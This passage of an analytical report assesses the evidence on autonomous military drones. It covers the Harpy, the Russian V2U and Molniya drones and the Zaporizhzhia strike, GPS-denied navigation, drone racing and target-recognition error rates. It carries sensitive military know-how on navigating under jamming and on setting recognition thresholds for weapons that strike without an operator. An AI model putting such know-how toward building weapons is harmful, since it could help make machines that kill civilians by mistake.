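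- What happens when a drone may change its own plan? Hepworth and colleagues need machines that stay faithful to a commander's purpose even when they depart from the instructions.
- Does less contact with an operator give better results, and can a person who supervises many drones notice a mistake in time to stop it? The Air Force's plan to move people "on the loop" assumes that such supervision is worth something.
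- Can anyone test these drones well enough before using them? Directive 3000.09 requires such tests, GovAI wants better ones, and the Red Cross would ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict.

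## What drones have done without an operator so far

Some reports from Ukraine suggest that drones have already selected and attacked targets on their own. The reports differ in quality, and they use "fully autonomous" for different kinds of machines. The term may describe a drone that only lacks a radio link, one that picks out an object at a place its operators chose, or one that attacks whatever it finds in an area.

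### How the predictions of 2013 turned out

Marra and McNeil rated most American drones of 2013 at levels 0 to 2 on the Air Force Research Laboratory's scale. At level 2, a drone can only carry out a mission that people may change. They expected later drones to reach levels 4 to 6 and beyond, adapting to faults and cooperating with one another. They also predicted cameras that direct themselves, unaided landings on aircraft carriers, flights lasting years, and swarms. They worked from public information and warned that the US military might have more autonomous drones than it disclosed.

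The predicted carrier landing happened almost at once. On 10 July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental Northrop Grumman aircraft, landed on the USS George H.W. Bush with nobody steering it. On a later approach that day it detected a fault in a navigation computer and diverted to an airfield ashore, which is roughly what levels 3 and 4 describe. The Navy never put the X-47B into service and chose to develop an uncrewed refuelling tanker instead.

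Flights lasting years have not happened. The solar-powered Zephyr stayed up for 67 days in 2025, which was then the record for a drone.

Drones can partly direct their own cameras. Consumer drones have been able to keep a moving person in the picture since the mid-2010s, but the user picks the person. Marra and McNeil had in mind a reconnaissance drone that decides for itself what is worth looking at. A drone that hunts for targets has to do something similar, and the evidence for such drones comes mostly from the disputed cases in Ukraine.

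Drone swarms appeared in trials before they were used in combat. In October 2016, three US Navy fighters released 103 small drones, which flew in formation and adjusted to one another without a person steering each one. The Indian news site Firstpost, citing The Wall Street Journal, later described a night mission in which three Ukrainian drones flew towards a Russian position and decided among themselves when to strike. This was a small swarm, and deciding when to attack is different from choosing what to attack.

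Marra and McNeil also cited a 2003 forecast, since proved wrong, that US forces would be "largely robotic" by 2025. The United States still had about 1.3 million people on active duty that year, and the Pentagon didn't announce its Autonomous Warfare Command until 2026. The forecast fits Ukraine better, since drones do much of the fighting there, but people still fly most of them. A drone can affect a battle without any autonomy. During the Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers waved white bedsheets and undershirts to surrender to a Pioneer reconnaissance drone, which an operator was flying by remote control.

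The predictions were reasonably accurate about what engineers could demonstrate but inaccurate about how soon armed forces would depend on it. They also focused on American aircraft, whereas the recent claims about drones selecting targets in combat are mostly about cheap drones used in a war between two other countries.

### Harpy and the meaning of "first"

Israel's Harpy has been in service since the 1990s, before the weapons that headlines have called the first autonomous ones. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy radars. The Harpy circles there for hours, compares any radar signals it detects with a stored library, and dives at a source that matches. Nobody approves the attack on that specific radar, and the crew may not have known it was there. The Harpy therefore meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon system.

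The Harpy has caused less alarm than a drone that hunts people or vehicles, mainly because it has the narrow task of attacking air-defence radars, which emit a distinctive signal and are nearly always military objects. However, it cannot detect what is next to the radar, and it loses its target if the crew switches the radar off. Its Israeli successor, the Harop, addresses the second problem with a camera that an operator can use to pick a target, which makes it less autonomous than the Harpy in that respect.

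The new claims from Ukraine are therefore about a specific kind of autonomous target selection, in which software recognises targets from camera images in places where civilians, soldiers and vehicles may all be present.

### CSIS changes its assessment

In a 2025 paper, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS found no full autonomy on Ukraine's battlefield. Drones at that time mostly used software for terminal guidance, a more capable version of what laser-guided bombs have long done when they steer themselves to a spot that a person has marked. Marra and McNeil put such bombs at level 1 at most.

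A year later, Bondar (2026) judged in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", an attack drone called the V2U.

Ukrainian specialists examined intercepted V2U drones and found none of the communication parts that an operator would need to control them, but did find computers powerful enough to run recognition and decision software. The drones' behaviour is also evidence of autonomy. They flew in places where jamming should have stopped them, selected targets independently, and coordinated in groups using visual markings.

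The missing radio is good evidence that nobody flew the drone, but a Tomahawk missile also flies without a pilot, to a target its crew chose before launch. A powerful computer shows only what a drone is capable of. The claim that the drone was "fully autonomous" therefore rests mostly on reports that it selected its own targets. These reports are harder to check, because an observer who sees a drone turn towards a building cannot easily tell whether software found the building or a person entered its position beforehand.

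Bondar relied on open sources and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel, and used no classified material. The sources included more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some of them closed groups of engineers and volunteers who build equipment for the war. Foreign specialists on the Russian armed forces helped check the technical interpretation. The inspection of the drones came from one side in the war, so "likely" seems the right word.

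The assessment also changed partly because the two papers used different standards. The 2025 paper applied the Pentagon's demanding definition of autonomy. Bondar's 2026 paper sets aside whether Russia has achieved autonomy "in a doctrinal sense" and describes the result as "functional independence at the tactical edge", meaning that individual drones at the front can do certain things alone. A drone could meet that description and still fail the Pentagon's test. The two papers therefore conflict less than their main findings suggest, although the V2U appears to be a real advance on what CSIS found earlier.

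### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case involves another Russian drone, the Molniya, which is small and looks like a model aeroplane. According to Bondar, civilian engineers and volunteers developed it at "garage" level before the Russian state paid for mass production.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and that onboard software chose the exact target once it was close, most likely propane tanks. Kramer's sources were drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian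 deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) explains that the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get around a nearby building.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, gives reasons to think that no operator was involved. The drones carried cameras but had no communication antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found that drones from these attacks contained the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small robotics computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could see terrain images, which helped the drone stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object it would recognise and attack.

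Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was a Jetson Orin. Bondar told Kramer that the module "is the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI, but the code seems better evidence. Ukraine's military intelligence has found the same model of computer in a Russian cruise missile, according to The Insider. A weapon could use it just to compare the ground below with stored images. The code's list of objects to attack is much harder to explain if people had already chosen the exact target.

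Meduza points out, however, that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the remains of two others. Nobody outside Ukraine has publicly confirmed what the code does. The officials' account is still fairly convincing, because several drones from the same series of attacks had similar equipment and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May.

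Whether the machine "chose its target" depends on how narrowly the target is defined. People chose the petrol station, but software chose the particular tank, or would have if the drone had got that far. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A lawyer could argue that the tanks at one named petrol station are such a group. Experts in Ukraine also describe the drone differently. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer that machines "are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

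Kushnikov's description fits the evidence better. People selected the city, the station and the kinds of object, and left the software a small choice at the end. The strike is still just as serious. The three people died because the drone hit a building and no operator could see them and steer it away.

Some retellings went further than the evidence. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, wrote that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar had claimed only that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI causing civilian deaths. Even that is uncertain because Bondar's April paper mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, though "casualties" can mean people who were injured.

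### An earlier Ukrainian trial

If one Ukrainian developer is right, drones killed people without an operator about two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike. Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist in June 2026 that a Ukrainian unit had tested ten such drones near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. The Ukrainian journalist Shpodareva (2026) relays the details in *Без оператора і без зв’язку* ("Without an operator and without a link"). The quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a set part of the front, then searched for targets and attacked them. Kokhanovskyy said that everything they found in the zone would be dead. The drones sent back no video, and nobody could contact them.

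Afterwards the unit sent piloted drones to inspect the results. Kokhanovskyy said the targets hit included several soldiers and one truck. He also said he had not been there and that the trial never led to wider use.

This would be a much greater delegation than in Zaporizhzhia, because people would have chosen an area and left the software to choose targets within it, including human beings. The Red Cross wants to ban this kind of use. But the evidence is far weaker than for Zaporizhzhia. No one has published wreckage, code or video, and the only person named as a witness did not see the trial. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the government in Kyiv has not confirmed the trial and is unlikely to, because it officially says it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

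The date is also slightly puzzling, because Kokhanovskyy placed the trial during Ukrainian counter-offensive operations. Ukraine's main counter-offensive near Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 its forces were defending Chasiv Yar. He may have meant a local counter-attack, or the trial may have happened earlier than he remembered.

The account is still plausible. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said in July 2026 that the country was testing AI systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes that no one has reported deaths from those tests. Fedorov's statement shows that Ukraine is willing to try such weapons, but it doesn't confirm what happened near Chasiv Yar.

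### Tests away from the front

In a Swedish test in January 2026, a drone ranked possible targets and struck one within limits that people had set beforehand. Ranking involves more choice than recognising a propane tank, because the software has to compare targets with one another. But testers know what is on the range and can keep bystanders away, so success in a test is weak evidence of how a drone would perform in a city or on a front line.

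American tests have concentrated on flying. In December 2022 AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in September 2023 it flew the aircraft in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with the two jets coming within about 600 metres of each other. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but the Air Force said they did not need to during the dogfights. In July 2023 AI software also flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a combat drone, for three hours. The YFQ-44A, a prototype of the Air Force's planned uncrewed wingmen, made its first flight in October 2025, without an operator working a stick and throttle.

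These aircraft choose their own manoeuvres in situations that change by the second, which is much harder than the flying a Molniya does. None of the tests gave software the authority to attack a real target, and the Air Force plans to leave that decision to a person. The drones in Ukraine are less capable, and at least one could not get round a building, but they have some freedom to choose what to strike.

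### Three cases, stage by stage

The table applies the three measures to the V2U, the Zaporizhzhia Molniya and the reported Ukrainian trial. The entries for the trial assume that Kokhanovskyy's account is true.

| Case and measure | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **V2U: independence** | High; no one points the camera | High; software interprets the images | Probably high; reports of independent target selection | High; no control link |
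| **V2U: adaptability** | Unknown | Some; finds its way despite jamming | Unknown | Unknown |
| **V2U: assertiveness** | Unknown | Unknown | Some; selects targets, but within unknown limits | High; strikes without asking |
| **Molniya: independence** | High; no one points the camera | High; software interprets the images | Mixed; people chose the site, software the object | High; no control link |
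| **Molniya: adaptability** | Unknown | Limited; relied on stored terrain images | Unknown | Poor on 6 July; hit a building |
| **Molniya: assertiveness** | Unknown | Unknown | Low; one site and set kinds of object | High; strikes without asking |
| **Trial: independence** | High; no video link | High; software interprets the images | High within the zone | High; no control link |
| **Trial: adaptability** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Some; reportedly hit soldiers and a truck |
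| **Trial: assertiveness** | High within the zone; searched freely | Unknown | High within the zone; attacked whatever it found | High; strikes without asking |

Thirteen of the 36 entries are unknown, and eight of those concern adaptability. Every entry for independence has at least a provisional answer, because an investigator can check a drone for an antenna. Assessing adaptability would require a record of failures as well as successes, and neither army has published one. For example, nobody has said how many of the ten drones in the Ukrainian trial hit anything, or whether any attacked the wrong target.

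The Harpy would also score high on independence at every stage. The ability to cope with varied and unfamiliar scenes would set the newer drones apart, but most of the table's gaps concern that ability. The rows on independence can be cited as evidence that full autonomy has arrived, but skeptics can reasonably ask for the missing evidence.

### What would show that no person chose the target

To confirm that a drone acted without an operator, an investigator would first have to rule out remote control. Finding no antenna or radio signal would help, but some drones in Ukraine receive commands through a long fibre-optic cable, which uses neither, so the investigator would also have to check for a cable.

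Even if nobody chose the target during the flight, a person may have chosen it before launch, so the next step is to check what people loaded into the drone. Coordinates, or a picture of one particular building, would mean that a person had already chosen the target. A list of categories, such as "truck" or "propane tank", would leave the software to choose, and the size of the search area would indicate how much choice it had. If Ukrainian officials have described the code correctly, the Zaporizhzhia evidence shows what was loaded.

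The best proof that a drone chose its own target would be a record from the flight listing the objects its software detected and the one it steered towards. Without that record, a strike on something that moved or arrived after launch would be strong evidence if the investigator had ruled out a pilot, because nobody could have entered the target's position in advance. An outside laboratory could also run the recovered software on test images to see what it picks. Such testing would matter particularly in Ukraine, where nearly all the technical findings come from one of the two armies.

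Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which would make unlawful attacks harder to verify and easier to deny. The Ukrainian trial has this problem. Footage from the piloted drones that inspected the area might still exist, but it would show what the quadcopters hit, not how they selected it. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could recover part of the record because some drones failed to explode and the computer's contents were unencrypted. Encryption on later drones could prevent such recovery.

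## Whether drones can navigate unfamiliar and jammed surroundings

The reports from Ukraine contain little information about how well drones without operators cope with unfamiliar places. In such places, a drone must at least determine its position, which jamming makes much harder, and avoid obstacles.

Most drones find their position by satellite navigation, usually the American GPS. The receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. Those signals are very weak by the time they reach the drone, so a modest transmitter can jam them by drowning them out. An enemy can also *spoof* the receiver with false signals that give a wrong position. Spoofing can be worse than jamming because the error may go unnoticed.

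A drone that loses its control link but still has GPS can fly to stored coordinates. If it loses GPS but keeps the link, an operator who recognises landmarks in the video can still steer it. If it loses both, it has to navigate with its own sensors.

### How position errors grow

The oldest substitute for GPS is inertial sensing. Accelerometers measure changes in speed and gyroscopes measure rotation. Software adds up the accelerations to get the drone's velocity, then adds up the velocities to get its distance from the last known position. Radio jamming has no effect on this, since the sensors need no signal from outside. But the software also adds up any accelerometer error twice, so a constant error of *a* puts the position wrong by ½*at*² after *t* seconds. Take an error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, as an illustration:

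- after one minute, ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 m
- after ten minutes, ½ × 0.01 × 600² = 1,800 m

If an accelerometer has a constant error, a flight ten times as long produces a position error a hundred times as large. Gyroscopes can cause the same problem, because an error of just 0.06 degrees in the software's estimate of which way is down makes a thousandth of gravity register as sideways acceleration. More expensive instruments drift more slowly but still need correcting on a long flight. Monarrez, Lukefahr and Morishita argued in *ScanEagle Secondary Controller*, a 2021 presentation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, that drones rely too heavily on GPS and need position fixes from other sources to limit inertial errors.

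A camera can reduce the drift. Software picks out distinctive points in one image, finds them again in the next, and uses their shift to calculate how the drone has moved. A short movement past nearby objects can look the same to a single camera as a long movement past distant ones, so engineers usually add inertial sensors to supply the scale, a combination called visual-inertial odometry. Its error grows roughly in proportion to the distance flown. If it drifts by 1 per cent, again an illustrative figure, the drone's estimated position is 100 m off after 10 km. At 20 m/s that flight takes 500 seconds, in which the accelerometer above would have built up an error of 1,250 m on its own.

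Both methods measure only how far the drone has moved from a known starting point. Map matching finds its position directly by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Mitchell, in *NAVAI Navigation Validated for GNSS-Denied UAS Operations*, compares inertial drift to a small map offset that slowly grows until the calculated position no longer fits the terrain. If the drone is 100 m off and gets a match accurate to 10 m, its error falls to 10 m and starts growing again from there. With a match every 2 km, the error would stay below about 30 m however far the drone flew.

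One housing estate may look much like another, so a drone can match its surroundings to the wrong place, which can be worse than finding no match. Many systems therefore use a *particle filter*, which tracks many possible positions for the drone and gradually discards those that fit the sensor readings poorly.

A drone that could be 100 m from its calculated position has to keep that position at least 100 m inside the boundary of a permitted area to guarantee that it stays within the area.

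### When each method fails

Map matching can use photographs, surface heights or magnetic readings, and these methods fail in different conditions. A drone with a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can compare the heights of buildings and trees with a height map. A drone can also measure small variations in the Earth's magnetic field caused by rocks in the crust and compare them with a magnetic map.

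| Condition | Inertial sensing | Camera tracking | Matching images to a map | Matching lidar heights to a map | Matching the magnetic field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open water** | Works, but drifts | Poor; waves move | Fails; no landmarks | Fails; no tall objects | Works if the area has a good map |
| **Fresh snow** | Works, but drifts | Poor; few distinct points | Poor; snow hides landmarks | Works near buildings and trees | Works |
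| **Night** | Works, but drifts | Poor without a thermal camera | Poor without a thermal camera | Works | Works |
| **Thick smoke** | Works, but drifts | Fails | Fails | Poor | Works |
| **Ground changed since mapping** | Works, but drifts | Works; needs no map | Poor where landmarks have gone | Poor where tall objects have gone | Usually works |

Magnetic matching looks best in the table, and Monarrez and colleagues recommended magnetic maps for places without recognisable visual features. But variations in the magnetic field are faint, the drone's own motors and wiring disturb the measurement, and some places have no good magnetic maps. Magnetic matching also gives a coarser position than a good image match. A drone that has to work in many places therefore needs several methods and software that detects when one of them has stopped working.

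### Measured results without satellite navigation

The most informative test was a contest that the German innovation agency SPRIN-D held at Erding airbase in Bavaria. Each drone had to fly a 9 km course through built-up areas, forest and open fields, staying below 25 m and without using satellite navigation. Half an hour beforehand, teams received a printed map showing the waypoints to within about 20 m, and they had to find a red flag at each one. The rules banned reconnaissance flights. The obstacles included buildings, trees and curtains of water from a fire engine.

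Nine teams from European countries competed, and only three flew autonomously for more than 100 m. Two of those three drifted badly and reached no more than two waypoints. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, from the Czech Technical University in Prague. The system used visual-inertial odometry and corrected the drift by matching lidar heights to a public height map. It kept only sharp height changes of more than 5 m, such as the edges of buildings and trees, because parked cars and bushes may have moved or grown since the survey.

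On the six reported competition flights, the corrected position was wrong by 6 to 11 m on average, against 8 to 53 m for odometry alone. The correction helped most where the odometry was worst, cutting the error from 53 m to 7 m on one forest flight. On two flights where the odometry was already good, it made the position 1 or 2 m worse. Because nobody could use GPS, the team had no exact record of the true positions and reconstructed them from footage of recognisable places. In an earlier test with GPS as a check, the team deliberately gave the software a starting position 32 m from the drone's real one, and the software reduced the error to about 4 m once it had detected some trees.

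Even so, the longest flight covered only 1,371 m of the 9 km course. Most flights ended because of low batteries or faults, and none because of drift. The drone averaged 1.2 to 1.7 m/s, about walking pace, and would have needed well over an hour to finish the course. Werner and colleagues also report that compass errors reached up to 30 degrees in some areas, and that drift rose sharply when the mounting that shielded the sensors from vibration failed. Over open fields the drone had little to match, so it mostly depended on odometry.

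Several other teams at Erding tried matching camera images to satellite photographs, but this was highly unreliable near the ground, where a drone sees walls and the undersides of trees. The method works much better from higher up. *AeroMap3D* (Deng and Sentis, 2026) reported an average error of 5.88 m over 55 km of flight at eight sites in Austin, Texas, which is about as accurate as an ordinary GPS receiver. The software first corrects for differences in scale and heading between the drone's image and the map. It also discards matches that fall on buildings, because the terrain map records only bare ground and would put a rooftop at street level. However, Austin is well mapped and has not been shelled, so the method may be less accurate in a war zone. A drone that flies high enough to use it is also easier for an enemy to see.

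*Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) calculates its average error only over the parts of a flight where the system had not drifted. A drone that was lost half the time could still have a very low average error, so the figure means little without the success rate, which the paper gives separately.

Results over the sea have improved too. The Naval Postgraduate School and the company Rhoman Aerospace flew a ScanEagle reconnaissance drone for six hours near San Clemente Island, off California, and simulated the loss of GPS and the link. Rhoman had adapted its visual-inertial software to moving waves, and the onboard computer continued the planned mission. The company puts the drift at less than 0.5 per cent of the distance flown. Łysoń (2026) points out in *Oślepili drona nad otwartym oceanem. Sześć godzin później wynik zaskoczył* that this could still mean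 an error of 500 m after 100 km. Nobody has disclosed how much of the six hours the drone flew without GPS, or given detailed results for night, heavy rain or rough seas. An error of 500 m might be acceptable for a drone returning to a ship, which it could then find with its camera. The US Navy says it has also landed a drone on ships without GPS or a pilot, according to Seapower Magazine's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026). Landing depends on the drone's position relative to the deck, so a map error matters much less at that stage.

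Magnetic navigation has also reached flight tests. Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ flew it on the Lumberjack drone in summer 2026, according to D'Urso (2026) in *Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ Explain How Lumberjack Is Preparing for GPS-Denied Operations*. *‘MagNav’ Sharpens Aircraft Navigation by 89% During Four-Hour GPS-Free Flight* (Elezhar, 2026) describes another test, in which navigation improved by 89 per cent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the starting error. An 89 per cent reduction would leave 1.1 km of a 10 km error, but only 11 m of a 100 m error.

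### Avoiding obstacles

A drone whose position is accurate to the metre can still hit a tree that is not on its map. To avoid the tree, the drone has to detect it, find free space, choose a path and turn in time. The Czech drone at Erding used lidar readings to build a three-dimensional map of its surroundings, up to 60 m square with the drone at the centre, and updated it ten times a second. Planning software then searched the map for a path that kept clear of every obstacle.

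Speed makes this harder in two ways. A tree 30 m ahead is six seconds away at 5 m/s but 1.5 seconds away at 20 m/s. Braking distance also grows with the square of the speed. Suppose a drone takes 0.2 seconds to react and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 3.5 m to stop from 5 m/s but 44 m from 20 m/s, so at the higher speed a map that extends 30 m ahead is too small. The drone could swerve instead, which usually takes less room, but only if it already knows which side is clear. Werner and colleagues say the size of their map limited the drone's speed, and so how far it could fly on one battery. A larger map would have needed more onboard computing power.

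Wires, bare branches and the nets that both armies in Ukraine hang over roads are especially hard to avoid, because a sensor may not detect them until the drone is close. Purdue University's IDEAS Lab has shown a quadcopter following a person between trees without GPS or a map, but the evidence in TechSpot's *Watch this autonomous drone chase a person through a forest* (2026) is a 44-second video, which is too short to show how often the drone crashes.

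### What drone racing has shown

Drone racing provides the best evidence on fast flight, because organisers time every run and crashes are public. In 2022 an autonomous drone called Swift became the first to beat champion human pilots, flying at up to about 22 m/s on an indoor track. Its designers published the result in 2023. Swift tracked its position using visual-inertial odometry from a stereo camera and software that recognised the gates. It had learned to fly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score), and its designers had trained part of its software on measurements from a motion-tracking system.

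Drones had less of that help in the Abu Dhabi race of April 2025. Organisers supplied identical drones with one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, and banned outside tracking. The drones flew two laps through 11 square gates, with openings 1.5 m wide, in a hall measuring 100 by 30 m. A team from Delft University of Technology won. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's design.

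One neural network marks the pixels that show a gate in each camera image. Other software finds the gate's corners and calculates the drone's position from the known size and position of every gate. It combines this estimate with inertial readings to fill the gaps between images. A second, very small network turns the estimated position and motion into motor commands 500 times a second. The team trained this network in simulation, randomly varying the simulated drone's properties so that the network would tolerate differences between the simulation and the real drone.

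The drone reached 28 m/s, finished its fastest run in 16.56 seconds and beat three human world champions in a knockout. The humans who finished their heats took between 19 and 24 seconds. But the organisers' results list no finishing time for any of the three champions, or for either side in the final, which suggests that crashes decided the contest as much as speed did.

Bahnam and colleagues are unusually open about failures. Their most reliable controller, which was also the slowest, completed 88 per cent of its 43 flights. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, which made the position estimate useless and caused several crashes. The team fixed this by having the software replace such readings with predictions from a model of the drone. On ten flights, interference from a badly placed cable corrupted 8 to 75 per cent of the camera images. The drone could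 complete the track with half its images corrupted, but with three quarters corrupted it flew more than 25 m without a usable image, passed through one gate and hit the next.

At the next Abu Dhabi championship, in January 2026, the human champion Minchan Kim beat TII Racing's drone by five heats to four. The drone flew the quickest lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds according to tbreak's *Man vs Machine*, but clipped a gate in the deciding heat. In *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), a researcher on the losing team said that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and that air disturbed by another drone can interfere with the sensors. Kim could also recover after a crash, which the drone could not. In a race between four autonomous drones, only one finished.

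These results are good evidence that a cheap onboard computer can control a drone at very high speed, even when its sensors partly fail. They are weak evidence that it could navigate a battlefield, mainly because the drone could work out its position from the gates. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) gives the Abu Dhabi track's length as 170 m, so a drone passed a landmark of known size and position about every 15 m, and its position estimate had little time to drift. Delft's software needed rectangular gates and could not detect other drones, and its drone hit one in a four-drone race. The hall had no wind, smoke or rain, and nobody moved the gates to deceive the drone.

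A newer contest, the AI Grand Prix, founded by the American arms company Anduril, tests unfamiliarity more directly. The track is not programmed into the drone in advance, though teams may get rough gate positions. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, follows the Czech team Remānguys at the Californian semi-final. Their drone looked for one gate, flew carefully through it and only then searched for the next. It came ninth of 15 and qualified for the final in Ohio. A Kazakh team's drone flew at full speed and crashed into the first gate. Two teams do not prove much, but the difference fits the limits of braking, since a drone that has to discover its surroundings as it flies must either slow down or accept more crashes. This contest is also indoors, with steady lighting.

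### Two readings of the evidence

Optimists can point out that Russia's V2U and Molniya drones already do some of this in war. A cheap attack drone doesn't have to be as reliable as an airliner. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces expect autonomous navigation only to bring a drone within a "reasonable radius" of its target. Accuracy of a few tens of metres may be enough if a camera can guide the drone the rest of the way.

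Sceptics can reply that the best figures come from companies, favourable conditions or prepared courses. At Erding, where the organisers controlled the conditions and did not let the teams survey the ground, six of nine teams could not fly 100 m. Most of those teams probably had less money than a large arms company, and they had to fly unusually low. But Erding was still easier than a front line, because nobody was trying to bring the drones down.

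The optimists and the sceptics are partly describing different flights. The evidence supports the optimists when a drone crosses mapped land by day, flies high enough to see landmarks and only has to reach the right area. It supports the sceptics when a drone flies fast and close to the ground, in bad weather or through a town that shelling has changed since the last survey. Drones searching for soldiers or vehicles often have to fly in these harder conditions.

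A field test could settle more of the disagreement if it combined conditions that have so far been tested separately. An independent team would choose routes of 20 km or more and disclose them shortly before launch. It would jam and spoof satellite signals, cut the link to the operator, and repeat the flights at night, in smoke and over snow and water. The routes would include new obstacles and ground that had changed since the drone's maps were made. Radar or cameras on the ground would track each drone's true position, because GPS would be unreliable.

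The organisers would have to count every launch, including drones that crashed in the first minute, and report how many arrived within a distance of the target fixed in advance. They should also record whether each lost drone detected that it was lost, because a drone that does can land or turn back, while one that does not may fly into the wrong village. If arrival rates in smoke and over altered ground stayed close to those on a clear day, sceptics would have little reason to doubt the drones' navigation. A steep fall would mean that the published successes depend on good conditions and that the operator's link to the drone is still worth protecting.

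## Whether drones can recognise the right target

A drone that has reached the right area still has to work out what is there. This ability is the second half of adaptability, and it belongs mostly to the orient stage of the decision cycle. Drones need it if they search for their own targets or if their rules allow them to attack only military vehicles.

### How an image becomes a label

CSIS describes target recognition as three steps. The software first detects an object of interest, then classifies it, for example as a vehicle, a person or a building, and finally tracks it from one image to the next.

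Drones usually classify objects with a neural network, which is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it on thousands of images that people have already labelled, rather than writing down what a tank looks like. For each image, the network computes a score for every label, and a training program adjusts the numbers so that the correct label scores slightly higher next time. The network picks up whatever colours, textures and shapes go with each label, as Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, explained to RFE/RL in June 2026. In Ukraine, obvious examples are the forest-green paint and the letter "Z" on Russian vehicles.

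When the trained network processes a new image, it typically converts its scores into fractions that add up to 1, such as 0.90 for "tank", 0.07 for "truck" and 0.03 for "tractor". The highest fraction is the confidence score. It is a probability only if the recogniser is *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, about 90 per cent of the objects it labels with a confidence of 0.90 are labelled correctly. Engineers can check this only on images whose correct labels they know. Unless they have added an "unknown" option, an object that fits none of the labels still gets one of them, because the fractions have to add up to 1.

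Designers then set a threshold, such as 0.80, above which the drone treats an object as a target. Lowering the threshold reduces missed targets but increases false alarms. A false alarm wastes a few seconds if the software only marks objects for an operator to look at, but it can kill someone if the drone attacks without an operator's approval. The same software therefore needs a higher threshold when nobody checks its output, and it will then miss more targets.

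Recognition also depends on distance. CSIS found that Ukrainian recognition range had grown from 300 m to an average of about 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. The portable jammers that Russian forces put around valuable equipment reach only about 200 to 300 m, so the longer range lets a drone lock on to its target before it loses its link. But a more distant target covers fewer pixels, which gives the software less detail to recognise it by. For example, if a camera is 1,920 pixels wide and has a 60-degree field of view, a truck 7 m long covers about 39 pixels at 300 m, 12 at 1 km and 6 at 2 km. A zoom lens gives more pixels but a narrower view. CSIS gives no error rates for its ranges, so it is unclear how often the software locked on to the right target.

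### Rare targets and false alarms

A recogniser can classify nearly every object correctly and still be wrong about most of the objects it flags as targets. In an invented example, a drone examines 10,000 objects with a recogniser that catches 95 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else.

| | 1 object in 50 is a target | 1 object in 500 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| **Targets present** | 200 | 20 |
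| **Targets flagged (95%)** | 190 | 19 |
| **Other objects present** | 9,800 | 9,980 |
| **Other objects flagged (2%)** | 196 | about 200 |
| **Share of alarms that are right** | 190 of 386, or 49% | 19 of 219, or 9% |

The software is the same in both columns, but the change in surroundings alone cuts the share of its alarms that are correct from one in two to one in eleven.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also catches fewer targets. If it cut false flags to 0.2 per cent but caught only 80 per cent of targets, about 44 per cent of alarms would be right in the second column, and the drone would miss four targets instead of one. A second look helps more if it is independent of the first. Two independent checks, each as good as the original, would both flag a target 90 per cent of the time and both flag another object only 0.04 per cent of the time, so about 82 per cent of alarms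 would be right. But consecutive video frames are not independent. Software that mistakes a tractor for a tank in one frame will probably do so in the next, because the tractor looks much the same. A heat camera comes closer to an independent check, though fog or rain can degrade both cameras at once.

A drone's search area therefore matters as much as its software. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that autonomous targeting is effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". In an armoured assault across a field, most of the vehicles are targets. Conditions are much worse on the roads up to 200 km behind the front where Ukrainian drones now hunt Russian supply trucks, because RFE/RL noted that civilians drive there too. The Red Cross has a legal purpose in proposing to confine autonomous weapons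 to places without civilians, but doing so would also make the weapons' alarms more reliable.

### When the scene differs from the training images

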